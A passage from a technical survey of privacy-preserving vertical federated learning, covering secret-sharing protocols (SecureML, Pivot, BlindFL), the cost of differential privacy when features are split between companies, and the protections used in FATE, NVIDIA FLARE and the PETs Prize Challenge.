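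Mohassel and Zhang use a garbled circuit for this, in which one party encrypts the truth tables of a small circuit and the other evaluates it without seeing the inputs. They found that a polynomial needs at least degree 10 to approach the accuracy of $\sigma$, so they replaced $\sigma$ with a function that is 0 below −½, 1 above ½ and a straight line in between. At a score of 4, this function gives a probability of 1, close to the exact 0.982. The residual for a customer with label 1 is then 0, compared with 0.5 under the Taylor approximation used with Paillier encryption.

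Multiplying decimals also adds digits. Two numbers with two decimal places give a product with four, and the extra digits would soon fill the available space. Each party therefore cuts the last digits off its own share, without communicating. The recombined result is almost always within one unit in the last place of the correct value, but in rare cases it is badly wrong. For a typical regression with 64-bit numbers, Mohassel and Zhang put the chance of at least one such failure during training at about 1 in 4,000.

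The largest cost is preparing the triples, which the parties can do before they have any data. This table gives SecureML's running times on 60,000 records with 784 features:

| Model | Training with triples ready | Total, including preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.9 s | 29 s |
| Neural network with 266 neurons | 653 s | 21,000 s |

Preparation took about 97% of the neural network's time. Mohassel and Zhang describe a much faster version in which the data owners generate the triples themselves. This version assumes that no data owner cooperates with a server, which is a problem when the companies run the servers. In the worked example, a retailer that had created the triple would know that $v$ is 5. When the parties opened the 8, the retailer could add 5 and get 13, which is 2 modulo 11, the residual it was not supposed to see.

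### Who holds the shares

The bank and the retailer can run the computation between themselves, or they can send shares of their data to servers run by outside operators. Earlier researchers had used two such servers for linear regression, and Mohassel and Zhang built the first system of this kind that trained neural networks. Their servers accept data split by rows, by columns or in any other way, because the original division no longer matters once everything is in shares, but in every case they have to do all the training on shares.

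With three servers, each can hold two of the three pieces of every number. Between them, the servers can then compute all nine products of pieces locally, so they need no prepared triples and each sends only one number per multiplication. However, any two servers can recover every number by combining their pieces.

| Arrangement | Who must not collude | What a company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The two companies compute directly | No outsider takes part | The opened result |
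| Two outside servers | The two servers | The opened result |
| Three outside servers, two pieces each | Any two servers | The opened result |
| Hybrid: local work in the clear, joint work on shares or ciphertexts | Depends on the joint part | The opened result and whatever the joint part hands over |

Hybrids exist because much of a vertical model involves only one company's data. Jin and colleagues, for example, keep the bottom models unencrypted and give only the joint part to three servers. In the two systems below, each company's features stay with that company.

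### Pivot: counting under encryption, choosing on shares

Pivot, the decision tree system from *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models*, uses Paillier encryption for sums and secret sharing for everything else. All the companies must take part to decrypt anything, so the bank cannot read the sums, which it can do in SecureBoost.

Take the four customers from the SecureBoost example, who made 1, 2, 3 and 6 purchases on credit, the last two of whom missed a payment. The bank sends the retailer two encrypted lists, (1, 1, 0, 0) for customers who paid and (0, 0, 1, 1) for those who did not. For each possible threshold, the retailer adds the relevant ciphertexts to get encrypted counts. Pivot rates a split by how much it reduces the Gini impurity, which for a group is

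$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2 ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group with label $k$. A group with a single label scores 0, and an even mix of two labels scores 0.5.

| Candidate split | Left: paid, missed | Right: paid, missed | Reduction in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 purchase | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0.17 |
| At most 2 purchases | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.50 |
| At most 3 purchases | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.17 |

In SecureBoost, the bank could work out all these counts. In Pivot, the companies instead turn each encrypted count into shares. In the earlier example, three parties added 30, 41 and 17 to an encrypted 12 and decrypted 100. The party that drew the 30 takes 100 − 30 = 70 as its share, and the others take −41 and −17. The shares add up to 12, but no party has seen that number.

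The companies then compute the three reductions on shares, with secure multiplications and divisions. To find the largest, they go through the candidates and keep a hidden running maximum. Each comparison produces a shared bit $s$, which is 1 if the new candidate is better, and the maximum becomes

$$\text{max} \cdot (1-s) + \text{new} \cdot s .$$

The parties compute this formula whichever candidate is better, so the steps don't reveal which one is. At the end they open only the winning candidate's number.

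With this division of labour, the number of records affects only the encrypted part of the computation. In Pivot's default test, three companies hold 15 features each, with up to eight thresholds per feature and four classes. Sharing the whole dataset of 50,000 records would require shares of 2.25 million feature values. Pivot instead needs shares of ten counts for each of at most 360 candidate splits, or at most 3,600 numbers per node.

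For 200,000 records, the basic version took 35 minutes to train a tree of depth four. Training entirely on shares would have taken about 22 hours, 37.5 times as long, while a version with no protection took less than a minute. The tests ran on a local network with 1,024-bit keys, which are too short to rely on for security, and the times exclude preparing triples.

Accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary software. A single tree classified 88.61% of the bank marketing records correctly, compared with 88.62%. On credit card data, an ensemble of trees built one after another reached 82.5%, compared with 82.7%.

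### BlindFL: weights that neither company can read

For neural networks, the joint part can be the layer that combines the companies' features. *BlindFL* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2022) splits every weight in that layer between the two companies. In the earlier example, the retailer's weight is 0.35 and the bank's is −0.05, so a customer with two purchases on credit and savings of 4 thousand scores 0.5.

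| Weight | Piece the retailer can read | Piece the bank can read |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's feature: 0.35 | 0.90 | −0.55 |
| Bank's feature: −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

Each company also has an encrypted copy of the piece of its own weight that it cannot read. They compute the score as follows:

1. The retailer multiplies its feature by the encrypted −0.55 to get an encrypted −1.1. It subtracts a random 0.7 and sends the result to the bank, which decrypts −1.8.
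2. The bank multiplies its feature by the encrypted −0.25 to get an encrypted −1.0. It subtracts a random −0.4 and sends the result to the retailer, which decrypts −0.6.
3. The retailer adds 2 × 0.90, its random 0.7 and the −0.6, and sends the total, 1.9, to the bank.
4. The bank adds 4 × 0.20, its random −0.4 and the −1.8 to get −1.4. Together with the 1.9, this gives 0.5.

The bank then runs the rest of the network unencrypted. It encrypts the residual, −0.378, and sends it to the retailer. The retailer multiplies it by 2 to get an encrypted −0.756, then subtracts a random 0.5, so the bank decrypts −1.256. With a step size of 0.1, the retailer's piece of the weight falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and the bank's rises from −0.55 to about −0.424. The weight is now 0.426, the same as ordinary training would give, and neither company has seen it or its gradient.

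Hiding the retailer's weight from the retailer blocks a label attack that encrypted gradients alone do not prevent. On one benchmark, a feature party in an ordinary split model could predict labels from its partial scores with an AUC of about 0.9, but with BlindFL it could do no better than guess. When Fu and colleagues let the retailer read its gradient and update its piece of the weight directly, it could predict the labels again, because the bank's piece then never changed.

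The published protocol has a similar weakness on the other side. The bank computes its own gradient and adjusts only the piece it can read, so the hidden −0.25 never changes. Fu and colleagues prove that infinitely many values of the retailer's data fit the scores the bank sees. But a regression over many customers might recover the −0.25, and with it the retailer's partial scores, as with the fixed hidden weight in the design by Cai, Chai and colleagues.

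BlindFL's speed comes from keeping the features at home. Many business datasets consist mostly of zeros, such as one column for every product a customer might have bought. A company can skip its own zeros, but servers that hold shares cannot tell which values are zero and have to process them all. The table gives the seconds that matrix multiplication took per batch of 128 records:

| Data | Features | Non-zero features per record | BlindFL | SecureML | SecureML, triples from an outsider |
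|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 28 | 28 | 0.066 | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| w8a, a standard benchmark | 300 | 12 | 0.021 | 1.214 | 0.016 |
| News posts | 62,000 | 80 | 1.817 | over 1,800 | 0.364 |
| Advertising | 10 million | 12 | 0.034 | out of memory | 47.083 |

SecureML with an outside supplier of triples was faster except on the sparsest data, but two companies would first have to find a supplier that both trust. The times exclude activation functions, and the machines had a 10-gigabit connection, which is faster than two distant companies would usually have. On every dataset tested, BlindFL's models performed about as well as models trained on the pooled data, and better than those using only the label party's features.

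### How large a model can train entirely on shares?

SecureML's 266-neuron network was the state of the art in 2017. *FALCON* (2020) covered AlexNet and VGG-16, image-recognition networks from 2012 and 2014. However, it estimated the training time for larger networks from a single step, at a few weeks to hundreds of weeks. *Adam in Private* measured full passes through the CIFAR-10 dataset for both AlexNet and VGG-16.

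*CryptGPU* (2021) moved the computation to graphics processors and trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 30 times as fast as FALCON. Private training still took roughly 2,000 times as long as ordinary training on the same kind of hardware. At that ratio, a model that normally trains in an hour would take about 83 days. Memory also limited VGG-16 to batches of 32 images. Jin and colleagues (2026) describe ResNet-18, a network from 2015, as previously infeasible to train entirely under secure computation.

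Recent work on language models avoids training from scratch. *VeilTune* (2026) fine-tunes RoBERTa-large, a public model with about 355 million weights, and runs all backpropagation on shares. It trains only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. On four tasks with few training examples, its accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

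At this scale, rare truncation failures matter more. VeilTune detects a corrupted step by the size of its gradient and discards it without either party learning which steps were skipped. The VeilTune paper calls it the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with backpropagation entirely under secure computation, although *PriFFT* (2025) had already fine-tuned language models on secret-shared inputs and weights.

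The bottleneck has shifted from multiplications to nonlinear functions. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that the softmax in a language model's attention layers, which requires exponentials, divisions and a maximum, accounts for 75% of the running time. *PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) still describes protected training as computationally intensive in practice and notes that most recent research covers only prediction.

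### What the opened result reveals

Secret sharing protects the numbers only until the parties open them. Pivot's basic version opens the whole tree, including the thresholds and the leaf labels. In the example, the retailer would see that customers with at most two purchases on credit get the label "paid" and the others "missed". It knows everyone's purchases, so it would learn all four labels. The bank knows the labels, so it could conclude that the customers who missed a payment made more than two purchases.

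Pivot's enhanced version hides thresholds and leaf labels even from the company whose feature the tree uses. The companies must then jointly decrypt a value for every record to update the hidden list of customers at each node. Training on 200,000 records took about 12 hours instead of 35 minutes. Each prediction also requires secure comparisons.

Mohassel and Zhang point out that the parties can keep a regression or neural network in shares in the same way and open only its predictions. Whoever receives the predictions can still use them to infer features. The parties can also add noise to the shares before opening a model, as Jin and colleagues do. They have to generate that noise in shares too, because a party that knew the noise could subtract it from the result.

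## Why does differential privacy cost more accuracy when features are split?

The servers in a secret-sharing protocol can add noise to a model before revealing it, which limits what others can learn from it about anyone in the training data. Horizontal systems already do something similar, and Google's keyboard models remain useful with the noise. In vertical training, the same privacy parameter ε reduces accuracy far more, partly because the noise often has to protect each customer separately.

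### What the guarantee protects, and from whom

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one unit, which the designer chooses. Suppose Ben made 2 purchases on credit, has 4,000 in savings and missed a payment.

| Unit | What may differ between the two datasets | Main adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Ben's purchases, savings and label | Someone who queries the finished model |
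| One party's part of a record | Ben's purchases | The bank |
| One party's whole feature set | Every customer's purchases | The bank |
| Label | Whether Ben missed a payment | The retailer |

A guarantee for Ben's whole record also covers each part of it, because changing only his purchases is one way of changing his record. Separate guarantees for the parts provide a weaker guarantee for the whole record. If the bank and the retailer each protect their part with an ε of 1, the simplest accounting gives Ben's whole record an ε of 2 against someone who sees both releases.

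*PBM-VFL* (Tran, Castiglia and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third unit in the table as "feature privacy". This unit is the most demanding, since a retailer with 100,000 customers has to hide 100,000 sets of values at once. Jin and colleagues use the second unit.

The definition also has to fit what the parties already know. *Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning* (Ranbaduge and Ding, 2022) aims to hide from the label party whether a person took part in training, but it also notes that companies that have matched their records know this from the start. A more useful definition compares datasets that both include Ben and differ only in the contents of his record, so that ε limits what the bank can learn about his purchases.

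### Noise on every record

Suppose a batch has 128 customers and the noise has standard deviation $s$. DP-SGD adds the noise once, to the sum of the customers' gradients, so the error in the average is $s/128$. In vertical training, the retailer sends the bank a separate embedding for each customer, so each one needs its own noise. The 128 independent errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{128}\,s \approx 11.3\,s$. The error in the average is

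$$\frac{\sqrt{128}\,s}{128} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{128}} \approx \frac{s}{11.3},$$

which is 11.3 times as large. Bringing it back down to $s/128$ would take a batch of $128^2 = 16{,}384$ customers.

Larger batches don't remove all of the error, because the noise passes through the model's nonlinear functions. If a customer's score is 0.5, the correct probability is 0.622. Noise that is equally likely to add or subtract 2 gives a probability of 0.924 or 0.182, which average 0.553. The model therefore underestimates this customer's risk on average, however many similar customers it trains on.

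Secure aggregation reduces the noise only slightly, because in vertical training it adds up parties instead of customers. In Tran and colleagues' protocol, each party turns every embedding entry $x$, which lies between $-C$ and $C$, into a count of heads from $b$ coin flips. The probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \beta x/C$, where $\beta$ is at most ¼. The parties use masks to add up their counts, and the server sees only the total $\hat q$. With $M$ parties, it estimates the sum as

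$$\frac{C}{\beta b}\left(\hat q - \frac{bM}{2}\right).$$

Suppose three companies hold the entries 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, with $C = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and 16 flips each. The probabilities of heads are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.575, so the expected total is 26 heads. If the total were exactly 26, the server would subtract 24, the number expected from fair coins, and divide by 4 to get the correct sum, 0.5. But the total varies randomly, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.86, which is larger than the sum.

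The privacy loss from one such sum is proportional to $b\beta^2/M$, where $M$ is the number of parties. When thousands of phones contribute to a sum, each phone therefore needs to add little noise, but with three companies the privacy loss is only three times smaller than with one.

### Batches that every party can see

DP-SGD also benefits from amplification by subsampling in the horizontal setting. If an observer doesn't know who is in a batch, each release reveals less about any one person, because that person was probably not in it.

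Suppose the bank and the retailer share 51,200 customers, and each training step includes every customer with a probability of 1 in 400, for an average batch of 128. If a step has an ε of 1 for the customers in it, its ε for a customer whose participation is secret is

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{e-1}{400}\right) \approx 0.0043 .$$

Twenty passes over the data take 8,000 steps. If observers don't know which records are in each batch, the small privacy losses from these steps partly cancel, and a standard composition theorem gives a total ε of about 2, with δ equal to 0.00001. If they do know, each of the 20 batches containing Ben counts in full, and adding their losses gives a total ε of 20.

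Vertical training makes it hard to keep batches secret, because every party has to process the same customers at the same step. In the basic protocol, the bank sends the retailer the identifiers of the customers in each batch. Tran and colleagues suggest that the parties generate the same batches from a shared random seed, which avoids sending the identifiers but still lets each party know who is in the batch. Jin and colleagues point out that a random order isn't secret from a party that has to follow it, since matching has given all the parties the same customer list.

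### Gradients for every customer

The gradients returned to the retailer also need noise, because the gradient for each customer can reveal that customer's label. Protecting each gradient separately raises the same problem as with the embeddings. Jin and colleagues judge that it would take so much noise that little useful information would remain.

Servers could instead compute the retailer's whole gradient on secret shares, sum it over the batch and add noise once. The retailer would then have to share the derivatives for every weight of its bottom model, so the overhead would grow with the size of that model.

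### A limit on any two-party protocol

No protocol can avoid the extra noise if two parties want protection that holds against unlimited computing power. *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2011, first published in 2010) proved this for inner products, the sums of products that vertical training needs.

Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy*, illustrate the problem with smoking and high blood pressure. One party knows which of $n$ people smoke, and the other knows which have high blood pressure. They want to know how many people have both, and each party's messages must satisfy differential privacy for its own list. The theorem covers lists of random zeros and ones. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the error is, with probability at least $1-\beta$, at least

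$$c \cdot \frac{\beta}{e^{\varepsilon}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt n}{\log n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A trusted third party with both lists could add noise of about $1/\varepsilon$ to the count, however many people there were.

The simplest two-party protocol, randomised response, comes close to this limit. The first party reverses each person's smoking status with probability $1/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 27% for an ε of 1, and sends the result. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 people have high blood pressure, and 2,000 of those 5,000 smoke. The second party sees about 2,269 reported smokers in that group. Because it knows how often statuses are reversed, it can correct this to about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 68. A trusted third party's answer would have a standard deviation of about 1.4.

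The limit exists because differential privacy must leave some doubt about every person, even for someone who has seen all the messages. With an ε of 1 and no other information, the second party can be at most 73% sure whether a given person smokes. For 5,000 people, these doubts add up to an uncertainty of roughly 30 in the count, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of people.

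The retailer's gradient is the same kind of sum, with the retailer's features in one list and the bank's residuals in the other. The factor of 11.3 in the noise calculation is $\sqrt{128}$, so it reflects a real limit as well as a crude method.

The 2010 version of the paper also made a mistaken claim about a larger gap, in which the error for a specially constructed function grows in proportion to $n$. The 2011 version proves this only for δ = 0. The bound on inner products also holds for a positive δ that is small compared with $1/n$.

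The parties can avoid the bound by accepting protection that holds only against attackers with limited computing power. They can then use secure computation to replace the trusted third party and add the noise once. Haitner and colleagues showed that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because any two-party protocol that clearly beats the bound could be used to build a key-agreement protocol, a basic tool of public-key cryptography. *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that the bounds apply only to classical protocols, so they do not rule out better quantum ones.

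### Protecting only the label

If the main worry is that the retailer will learn the labels, the label party can protect them without the retailer's help. Label differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one person's label and treats the features as public. The label party can apply randomised response once, before training, and use only the altered labels from then on. Training on these labels cannot weaken the guarantee, however many passes it takes, so the label party needs neither secret batches nor noise on each gradient.

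With two classes, the bank can correct for the reversed labels on average. At ε = 1, it replaces a reported 1 with 1.58 and a reported 0 with −0.58, which averages to the true label. The gradient of logistic regression is linear in the label, so it is also correct on average. The attack that infers labels from the signs of the gradients then recovers only the reported labels, which are right 73% of the time.

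The loss of accuracy is greater for rare events. If 50 of 1,000 customers missed a payment, the altered labels show about 292 customers as having missed one, and only 37 of them did. The loss also grows with the number of classes. With ten classes and an ε of 1, randomised response keeps the true label only 23% of the time.

Label differential privacy limits what the retailer learns from Ben's own label. It doesn't stop the retailer from learning a general pattern and applying it to Ben, so an accurate bottom model can still help predict labels. Kang and colleagues tested many protections against many attacks and found it difficult to prevent model completion, an attack that uses this pattern and a few known labels. Label differential privacy also doesn't protect the retailer's features, which still reach the bank as embeddings.

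### Noise on embeddings, weights or the objective

Adding noise to embeddings remains common despite the lost accuracy because it needs no extra cryptography. Kar, Saha and colleagues (2026) use it in *BVFLMSP* to predict cancer survival from clinical records, microRNA and DNA methylation held by different organisations. Each organisation adds Gaussian noise to each patient's embedding before sending it to a central server. The researchers report that the predictions remain good under strict privacy budgets.

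Ranbaduge and Ding instead add noise to the weights of each party's model, with three to five feature parties. On their datasets, the models were less accurate than models without noise when ε was below 10. They set δ to 0.001, which is loose for their census data of about 26,000 training records. A method that published each record in full with probability 0.001 would satisfy that δ and expose about 26 people on average.

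Adding noise to the weights but leaving the embeddings exact also protects less than adding noise to the embeddings. With a single feature, the ratio of two customers' partial scores does not depend on the weight, so the bank can still use it to compare them.

An older approach, objective perturbation, adds one random term to the error that training minimises. It can protect the final weights of a simple model, but not the scores that vertical parties exchange during training.

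Publishing artificial data avoids repeated releases. In *Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) have each party compare pairs of its customers on every feature and apply randomised response to the results. A server uses these comparisons to estimate how the parties' features are correlated, then generates artificial records with similar correlations. Anyone can analyse these records repeatedly without further privacy loss.

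The uncorrected comparisons give a biased estimate, and adding more customers doesn't remove the bias, so Tang and colleagues use the same kind of correction as in the smoking example. The ε in their randomised response applies to a single comparison. Each customer's value is compared with every other customer's, so protecting the value itself at the same ε would require much more noise.

### Fewer exchanges

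Another way to reduce noise is to release less often. For a fixed ε, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of releases. If the parties take five local training steps per exchange instead of one, they can cut the noise by a factor of about 2.2, but they then train on out-of-date information from one another.

In FedBCD, each party updates its own part of the model several times between exchanges. Another method uses ADMM, an optimisation technique that splits training into smaller problems and adds a penalty when the parties' partial results disagree. Jin and colleagues tested both methods with 1, 5, 10 and 30 local steps and found that five worked best. They also found that ADMM is very sensitive to the size of the penalty, so the penalty has to be tuned again for each new setting.

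The published ADMM method reports a lower ε by assuming that the batches are secret, even though all the parties have to draw the same ones. Its true ε against a partner that knows the batches is therefore larger than stated.

### Noise inside a three-server computation

Jin and colleagues imitate the trusted third party with three servers that compute on secret shares. Their simplest protocol trains only the top model and leaves the bottom models fixed:

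1. Each company runs its bottom model on all its customers and sends shares of the embeddings to the servers. The label party also shares the labels. The embeddings never change, so the companies do this only once.
2. At the start of each pass, the servers shuffle the shared rows without any server learning the new order, and divide them into batches.
3. For each batch, they carry out one step of DP-SGD on the shares, with noise that they generated in shares beforehand.
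4. They open the model only after training.

No company learns who is in a batch, so the discount for secret batches applies again, and the noise goes on the sum.

A second protocol keeps the customers in a fixed order to save the time spent on shuffling. This loses the privacy benefit of shuffling, so the protocol uses correlated noise, where each step's noise cancels part of the noise from earlier steps. The DP-FTRL method that Google used for Gboard is based on the same idea.

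In a simple version, the noise at each step is a new random draw minus half of the previous step's noise. A draw of 1 adds 1 to the sum of the updates, then −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, which total about 0.67. Each customer now affects two steps of the protected sequence, so the draws must be about 12% larger, but the noise that remains in the model is still about a quarter smaller than with independent draws. The actual protocol cancels noise over as many steps as there are batches in a pass. This suits vertical training, where the batches follow a fixed order and each customer appears exactly once per pass, at regular intervals.

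A third protocol also trains part of the bottom models. Each company chooses a small layer of its model, computes how each customer's embedding depends on that layer's weights, and shares the results with the servers. The servers compute the layer's gradient for every customer, shrink the gradients, sum them, add correlated noise, and return the noisy total to the company. The company then solves a system of linear equations to estimate each customer's gradient.

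This is the same algebra as the attack that recovers labels from a batch gradient. In the earlier example, the retailer's customers had features (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and it recovered residuals of −0.4 and 0.7 from the total (−0.4, 0.7, −0.1). If the servers add noise of (0.6, −0.3, 0.4), the retailer receives (0.2, 0.4, 0.3), and the best fit gives residuals of 0.03 and 0.32. The first now has the wrong sign, so the retailer can no longer rely on it to reveal the label. But such estimates can still help train the model over many batches. They satisfy the same privacy guarantee as the noisy total because the retailer computes them from that total and its own data.

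### Accuracy and cost

The main tests used CIFAR-10, with each image split between two companies. Each company's bottom model was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and the top model was a single layer. The table shows accuracy after 100 passes with a δ of 0.00001. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure shuffling | 63.7% | 73.9% |
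| Correlated noise | 65.1% | 74.4% |
| Correlated noise, bottom models partly trained | 66.0% | 74.8% |
| Noise on each embedding | 10.3% | 28.2% |
| No protection | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Adding noise inside the secure computation can therefore produce a usable model, whereas adding it to each embedding leaves the model almost unusable, but it still lowers accuracy by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Training for longer isn't always better. After 20 passes, secure shuffling reached 69.4% accuracy at an ε of 1, compared with 90.0% for the unprotected model.

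Noise on each embedding is a weak baseline, however, and methods that exchange less often come much closer. This comparison used 20 passes and a looser limit on gradient length:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split learning with noise | 29.7% | 34.4% | 40.4% |
| ADMM | 65.8% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| FedBCD | 68.2% | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| Secure shuffling | 66.7% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| Correlated noise | 67.1% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
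| Correlated noise, bottom models partly trained | 68.5% | 72.5% | 73.6% |

At an ε of 1, FedBCD beat two of the three secure protocols without needing outside servers, though it relies on different trust assumptions than they do.

Jin and colleagues also measured how much accuracy their third protocol loses because the batches aren't secret. They built a version whose privacy calculation treats the batches as secret even though the companies know them, and it reached 84.5% at an ε of 4 after 100 passes. The valid version reached 74.1% at an ε of 5, in a run with a tighter limit on gradient length. They don't propose using the first version, because its privacy guarantee fails against the companies themselves.

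The results depend heavily on the public data. Secure shuffling reached 80.2% accuracy at an ε of 1 with bottom models pretrained on CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble those in CIFAR-10. A bank and a retailer training a model together may have no comparable public data. With correlated noise, accuracy also depends on the training settings. After 20 passes at an ε of 1, it was 69.3% with one setting and 51.7% with another. Trying several settings on private data uses some of the privacy budget, and the reported ε values don't include this privacy loss.

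A membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.68 against the unprotected model and at most 0.52 against the protected ones, where 0.5 is random guessing. The test used an ε of 8, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of almost 3,000. That is a weak formal guarantee, so the low AUC shows only that this attack failed.

The running times below are for one batch of 128 images. The tests simulated all three servers on a laptop and left out the random values that the servers prepare in advance.

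| Protocol | Local network | Wide-area network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure shuffling | 14.9 s | 83.9 s | 474 MB |
| Correlated noise | 14.6 s | 82.6 s | 454 MB |
| Correlated noise, bottom models partly trained | 132.8 s | 686.6 s | 6.2 GB |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches per pass. At the local-network speeds, 100 passes would take almost a week with fixed bottom models and about two months with partly trained ones. Partly training the bottom models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in the 100-pass test. Jin and colleagues attribute the small gain to the strong noise, which makes the estimated gradients inaccurate.

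## Which adapted protocols are used in practice, and on what trust?

Systems that companies can install today use much lighter protection than three servers computing on secret shares. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that few vertical systems have reached real applications. The best evidence of what is used in practice comes from open-source frameworks and from a government prize that had teams build working prototypes.

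### What the frameworks encrypt and what they open

FATE, the framework that Cai, Fan and colleagues timed, offers two designs that rest on different trust assumptions. One relies on a trusted third party, which must not collude with either company, to decrypt masked gradients. Liu, Zou and colleagues assumed this design for their batch-gradient attack because real projects such as FATE use it.

FATE's second design is SecureBoost, which needs no third party, but the feature party has to accept that the label party decrypts its sums.

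NVIDIA's toolkit FLARE divides the work in the same way for vertical XGBoost. The first version had no encryption and relied on the parties trusting one another with the gradient statistics, as Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE*. Encryption is now available, but the companies have to switch it on.

The table shows who can read what in three of the modes that NVIDIA's *Federated Learning for XGBoost* describes. A histogram here lists, for each range of a feature's values, the sum of the derivatives that XGBoost uses to choose splits.

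| | Horizontal, encrypted | Vertical, not encrypted | Vertical, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | Each client's histograms | None | Each customer's derivatives |
| Holder of the decryption key | Every client | None | Label party |
| Readable by the server | No histograms | Derivatives and histograms | No derivatives or histograms |
| Readable by clients or feature parties | The total histograms | Each customer's derivatives, and so the labels | No derivatives |
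| Readable by the label party | Does not apply | Each feature party's histograms | Each feature party's histograms |

The server must not collude with any client in the horizontal mode, because every client can decrypt the others' histograms. In the encrypted vertical mode, a label party would gain little by colluding with the server, since it already receives every feature party's histograms. The feature parties therefore have to trust the label party.

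Both protections follow from a judgement about whose data matters most. NVIDIA's *Secure Federated XGBoost Design* calls the label party the "major contributor" and treats its labels as the most valuable asset, so the vertical mode mainly protects labels from feature parties. A retailer that sells access to its data might consider its features more valuable.

The vertical mode also takes more computation. With 30 features of 256 ranges each and two derivatives to sum, a horizontal client encrypts 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 numbers per histogram, however many customers it has. A vertical label party with 284,807 customers encrypts two numbers per customer, or 569,614 for each tree. NVIDIA considers the horizontal encryption too light to need a graphics processor. The vertical mode defaults to Paillier encryption on graphics processors. NVIDIA's *Security for Data Privacy in Federated Learning with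 CUDA-Accelerated Homomorphic Encryption* reports that this is 4.6 to 36 times as fast as other suppliers' software on ordinary processors.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the readable histograms may let the label party reconstruct data. To estimate the risk, it cites TimberStrike, an attack that estimates the training records from a finished tree and its stored sums. TimberStrike reconstructed 65.8% of a diabetes dataset with 768 records, but only 8.7% of a credit card dataset with 284,807. Values close enough to the originals were counted as correct.

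NVIDIA now removes the most revealing sums from the trees that horizontal clients send. In the vertical mode, the label party needs those sums to choose a split, so they cannot be removed. The label party can also combine them with its own labels and features, which the low figure for the credit card data does not account for.

The companies can hide each split's threshold from everyone except the feature's owner, but only if XGBoost itself runs on CPUs. A stronger design would have the feature parties find the best split under encryption and reveal only that split. NVIDIA lists this as future work because its encryption cannot yet support the calculation.

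### A prize for detecting financial crime

NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge* describes a competition that the UK and US governments ran between 2022 and 2023, with a combined prize pool of $1.6 million. NIST ran the American side with the National Science Foundation. One task was to detect anomalous international payments in artificial data from Swift, which runs the messaging network that banks use for transfers. Entrants had to protect both inputs and outputs, and separate red teams then attacked the finalists' prototypes.

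The data was split both vertically and horizontally. The payment network had the labels, the amount, the currency and the account details that the sender had typed in. Each bank had the correct account details for its own customers only, along with a private flag on each of their accounts that recorded, for instance, whether the bank was monitoring it or had suspended it.

Scarlet Pets, the team from Rutgers University that won first prize in the US, avoided joint training altogether. Asif, Min and colleagues, in *U.S.-U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, describe how the banks' information became one extra column in the network's own table:

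1. The banks agree on a secret key that the network does not know.
2. Each bank uses the key to turn the details of every unflagged account into a code, and records the codes in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that can show whether an item is probably on a list.
3. The network combines the banks' filters into one.
4. For each payment, the network sends hashes of both accounts' details to the sending bank, which returns their codes.
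5. The network looks up the codes in the filter, records the answers, and trains an ordinary XGBoost model by itself.

Suppose a filter has eight bits and each code sets two of them. Ana's account at one bank sets bits 2 and 5, and Ben's account at another sets bits 3 and 5. The combined filter is 01101000. Cara's code points to bits 3 and 7. Bit 7 is 0, so she is not on the list, and either her details are wrong or her bank has flagged her. An account that is not on the list would pass by mistake if its code pointed to bits 2 and 3, but longer filters make this rare.

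The method required little work from the banks. With four banks, each needed about 40 seconds, and the network needed 17 minutes. The network could then try other models without asking the banks for anything more.

It worked because the useful part of the banks' data could be reduced to one yes-or-no answer per account. The organisers' data needed only a single filter, and the network's own columns gave an average precision of 0.91, which rose to 0.97 with the banks' column. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.01 because 1% of payments were anomalous. A retailer with hundreds of useful columns could not reduce them to one answer so easily.

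The method leaves the new column exposed, so the network learns, for each payment, whether either account is flagged or has incorrect details. If the same details went through in an earlier payment, they must be correct, so a failed lookup suggests that the bank has since flagged the account. Asif and colleagues call some leakage of this kind inevitable. Even someone with only the finished model can compare it with one trained without the banks' data, and the payments that only the finished model marks as anomalous probably involve flagged accounts.

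Their proof also assumes that the network does not collude with any bank. All the banks have the same key, so if one bank gave it to the network, the network could check anybody's account details against the filter, including those of customers at other banks. They suggest relaxing this assumption with threshold encryption, which requires several parties to decrypt together.

### Noisy flags and a separate collector

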